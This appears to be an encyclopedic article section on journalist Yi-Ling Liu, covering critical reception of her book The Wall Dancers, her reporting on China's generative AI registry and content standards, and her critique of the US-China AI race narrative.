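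### Reviews and prizes

The trade reviews were very favourable. Publishers Weekly called the book a "vital and subversive window" into a closed-off online world, and Kirkus Reviews read it as a global cautionary tale. Kuo, who had lived in Beijing through much of the period, found it "uncannily relatable". Kuo and Wang both knew Liu before publication, and Wang calls her a friend and role model, so their praise is less independent.

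In longer reviews, critics admired the portraits but questioned how much they explain about the Chinese internet. Elizabeth Lawrence, a historian, wrote in Asian Review of Books' *“The Wall Dancers” by Yi-Ling Liu* that Liu excels at the magazine-style profile, but that the book is only indirectly about the Chinese internet. Rebecca Liu (2026), in *Why We Misunderstand the Chinese Internet* in The Nation, likewise found Yi-Ling Liu more interested in countercultures than in the internet itself. She wanted an analysis of what going online had meant to these people in the first place. She suggested that anonymous speech felt liberating partly because the Cultural Revolution had taught an older generation that speaking in person was dangerous.

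Rebecca Liu also asked whether reading about the dancers was like trying to understand the United States through the leaders of the Democratic Socialists of America. The book mentions the angry young nationalists known as "little pinks", but none of them is a main character. Lawrence wanted to hear from people for whom the censored internet is good enough. Nataliia Sova, the reviewer for Strange Horizons, wondered what factory workers, teachers and farmers think of it.

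Liu says in the introduction that she chose to write about people on the margins, so it is a little unfair to fault her for not writing about farmers. The objection has more force against her larger claim that people must learn to read China's internet to understand the country and where it will go. Five exceptional people can show what was possible there, but not how many others wanted the same things. A nationalist happy with the wall would have tested her account harder than another artist would. Eric comes closest to an ordinary user, which may be why Lawrence found his change of heart so interesting.

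Sova also complained that Liu explains Chinese politics carefully but assumes her readers already know what Trumpism is, and that she often sees Chinese identity through its relationship with the United States. Most of the main figures took inspiration from American music, companies or ideas, so this focus comes partly from the choice of subjects. The book still leaves out people who knew about Western ideas and never found them attractive.

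On 15 May, the Orwell Foundation's *Finalists announced for The Orwell Prizes in Political Writing and Political Fiction* (2026) listed the book among eight finalists for the 2026 Orwell Prize for Political Writing, a British award. The judges praised the book's deep reporting and its attention to marginalised communities. The Orwell Foundation's *Orwell Prize winners announced at ceremony at University College London* (2026) reports that the prize went to Karen Bartlett on 25 June for *The Escape from Kabul*, about Afghanistan's female judges. Pan Macmillan says that Liu's book was also shortlisted for the Moore Prize.

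## Reporting and views on AI, 2025 to 2026

By the time *The Wall Dancers* came out, Liu was a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporting on AI. The OPC Foundation's notice of the book's publication mentions the residency, but neither it nor the biographies attached to her 2026 interviews and talks give a start date. Most of her work on AI is in two 2026 articles. In January, WIRED published her report on China's algorithm registry. In May, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, published her history of the claim that the United States is in an AI race with China.

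### The algorithm registry

The registry now lists chatbots, but Carnegie Endowment (2022) traces it to a regulation on recommendation algorithms, which determine what people see in a feed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the work on these rules, which took effect in March 2022. Since 2023, developers have also had to file generative AI models before the public can use them, as Zilan Qian explains in *China's AI Landscape*.

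A company with its own model needs a national filing, while a company whose app uses a model someone else has already filed registers with its local regulator. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a new model and two to three for a service built on an existing one.

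The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets safety requirements for these services. It is aimed mainly at those with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This wording fits Liu's view that the firewall exists above all to prevent collective action. A regulator worried mainly about dangerous machines would probably have chosen a different test, such as a model's capabilities.

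The standard lists 31 risks. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes the risks in an earlier version as falling into five categories. Twenty-nine of the 31 define what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy" information. Before collecting training data from a source, a developer must check a random sample, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is of this kind. Once the model is trained, at least 90% of its sampled output must be free of all 31 risks before any further processing. The service must refuse questions that are plainly extreme or plainly meant to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and answer all others. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, links the 2024 version of these requirements to the security assessment in China's interim measures on generative AI.

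Chatbot developers have to guess less than Weibo's censors did, because they have written categories and a pass mark, and some of them helped to write the rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud were among the drafting organisations, as was a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies still have to judge which answers fall into a category. The American research centre CSET, which published the English translation, thinks it is unclear whether the state can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

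The CAC publishes the results, which is the most useful part of the system for outsiders. Each entry gives the tool's name, its owner, the province and the approval date, often with a line on what it does. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025. All but 505 were on an older list for "deep synthesis", which covers many simple products as well as advanced ones. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, including a customer service chatbot and an algorithm that makes dance videos. DeepSeek had three, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how inventive a company is.

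By November 2025 Qian had more than 6,000 records. She found that private companies led in both developing and using models, while state bodies mostly built narrow tools, such as medical assistants for public hospitals. Five provinces and cities accounted for over 80% of the activity. Part of this comes from local governments competing for filings. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its maximum reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, so some companies may have filed a model mainly to collect the money.

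Liu told The Wire China that the registry "tracks every single generative AI tool that is available". This overstates its coverage. The registry is a good record of what Chinese people can use, but Qian points out that it leaves out tools companies use only internally, military research and overseas operations. It also records families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. It is a poor record of what Chinese laboratories can do, because a company could build a much more powerful model for its own use and the model would not appear on the public list.

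Liu contrasted this system with the United States, where she called AI governance "a free for all". She was right that Chinese officials have many more tools, since they can hold up a product before anyone uses it. But her own article for Transformer describes state AI laws that American companies campaign against and the White House plans to discourage, which suggests the country has some rules. China's tighter control also serves censorship, so an American who wanted stronger safety rules would not necessarily want China's.

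### People who build AI and people who live with it

When The Wire China asked Liu what AI was doing to the Chinese internet, she gave an optimistic answer and a pessimistic one, and said the pessimistic one was more realistic. Her main worry was inequality. In Silicon Valley and in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, she had met competitive, excited people who felt in control of where AI was going. People elsewhere felt they had no say in how algorithms would shape their lives and no choice about taking part.

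She also worried about dependence on AI companions, saying that social media had "hacked our attention" and that AI was now doing the same to people's patterns of attachment. Her third concern was private life. She described the dance of 2026 as an inward one, in which people have to work out what they believe while algorithms feed them information, and decide which parts of their lives to keep off-limits to both the state and the market.

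These are a social reporter's concerns, and her evidence is mostly what she has seen and heard. She says much less about whether AI could escape human control. In the Transformer article, she mentions serious warnings about this as a reason for countries to cooperate, but doesn't assess them.

Liu places her hope in what users do with the technology. Her example was "vibe coding", in which people make software by describing what they want to an AI, though she called it only "a small silver lining". People who build apps this way are free to experiment, but they don't control the terms on which they use a company's AI. The people in her book had the same kind of freedom. Ma Baoli, for example, used the Chinese internet more inventively than almost anyone, but he never controlled the terms on which he used it.

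On 10 June 2026 Liu spoke about these themes to the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), an American non-profit. In its notice of the talk (2026), NCUSCR describes an anxiety about AI that people in both countries share, and asks whom the story of an AI race neglects. This seems to be her most recent public talk on the subject.

### How companies used the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* was a departure for Liu, who had told New America in 2021 that she avoided big-picture geopolitics. She based much of the article on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. A draft dated 28 April 2026 is on SSRN, a site for sharing academic papers. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*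 (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still cited it as unpublished in October, in support of the point that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. Liu cites a New Yorker report that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both won large contracts.

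Under President Biden, the idea of a race became government strategy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT came out the following month, officials grew more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Liu describes three ideas that spread among them: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. Paul Triolo gives a similar history in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, in which a general concern about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into a concern about China in particular.

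The Trump administration still wanted to win the AI race but changed what winning meant. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near, and for them winning meant getting the world to use American technology. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed, while Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted tighter export controls.

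So the same story supported both withholding chips from China and selling them. This is Liu's best evidence that companies invoke the AI race to justify what they already want. Lobbying also supports her claim. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support requests as different as faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

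Politicians in both parties now talk about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, doing so at a hearing in May 2025. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Liu discloses her own conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center. It has also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, both of which Liu names among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's approach. She therefore criticises a network that her own funder helped to build, which counts in her favour. But the foundation works on global catastrophic risks, so it is unlikely to object to an article warning that the race undermines safety rules.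 Qian's study of the registry also received a Tarbell grant, so it is not fully independent support for Liu.

### Whether China is racing

A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. Arms manufacturers gained from warnings about Soviet missiles, and those missiles existed. The case therefore depends on what China is doing, and Liu takes her evidence from plans, money and language.

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, is meant to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a widely useful technology, like electricity, more than a superweapon. Liu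 adds that the state has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as she thinks a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

She also reports that prominent Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. American companies have mostly bet on training ever larger language models. Liu concludes that American policymakers and technology executives have turned China into "a two-dimensional mirror" for their own fears and dreams of AGI. She makes a similar complaint about young Westerners who admire Chinese trains and robots, but the views of the policymakers and executives are tied to export controls and military budgets.

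The evidence about government is fairly convincing, and it fits Qian's finding that private companies lead and local governments compete for their business. The government's aims have not always been so modest, though. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping's order in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". A country can pursue that goal without believing in AGI and still be in a race of some kind.

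Liu's evidence about the laboratories is weaker. Government plans don't show what companies are trying to build. The US government has not centralised computing power either, yet several American companies are openly pursuing AGI. Liu acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Qian considers this a minority position among China's leading developers, but one or two of them would be enough to make a race. Liu's article quotes policy analysts but no one who works at a Chinese AI company, a noticeable gap for a reporter whose book depends on long conversations with insiders.

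Her argument about funding has a similar problem. She compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI, but Zhipu is a start-up, whereas Alibaba can fund AI from its other businesses. Chinese developers have also built competitive models with less money. Trivium says DeepSeek's model in early 2025 matched leading Western ones. In August 2026 the state-run Global Times reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the world's largest open-source model (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*). Size doesn't prove ability, but a developer would not train a model that large only for tasks such as answering customers' questions about deliveries.

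Some of Liu's critics would accept her facts and still disagree with her. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote two of the best-known essays in favour of staying ahead of China. As Liu summarises it, Amodei proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy, and warned that the survival of the free world was at stake.

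Neither man's argument depends on China already racing. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI" at some point, so he would predict a plan that leaves out AGI before then. Amodei worries about what an authoritarian state could do if it had powerful AI first, whether or not it had set out to win. Liu notes that Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion. This is a good reason to read him carefully, but refuting his argument would require showing that China couldn't catch up quickly once it tried, or that an American lead wouldn't bring the safety he expects.

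Rendall and colleagues attempt the second of these. They agree with Liu that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but most of their argument would stand even if it were. They warn that the United States might lose a race, that both sides might hand more military decisions to machines, misjudge each other's strength and end up in a war, and that either could build something no government controls. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), by contrast, treats the contest as a fact, describing in June 2026 "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between the superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an argument closer to Liu's, that the only real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

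Liu worries that American officials could provoke China into racing to build AGI by acting as though it already were. This is plausible, and the word "yet" in Rendall and colleagues' judgement makes it more urgent. It is also hard to test, because a Chinese push for AGI would look much the same whether American policy had provoked it or Chinese leaders had decided on it independently.

Her evidence of harm to cooperation is more direct, though it consists of a few incidents. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In Washington, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for discussing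 AI regulation on a panel with two Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

Liu also cites a Wall Street Journal report, published the week after Sanders's panel, that despite the race, the two governments were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.
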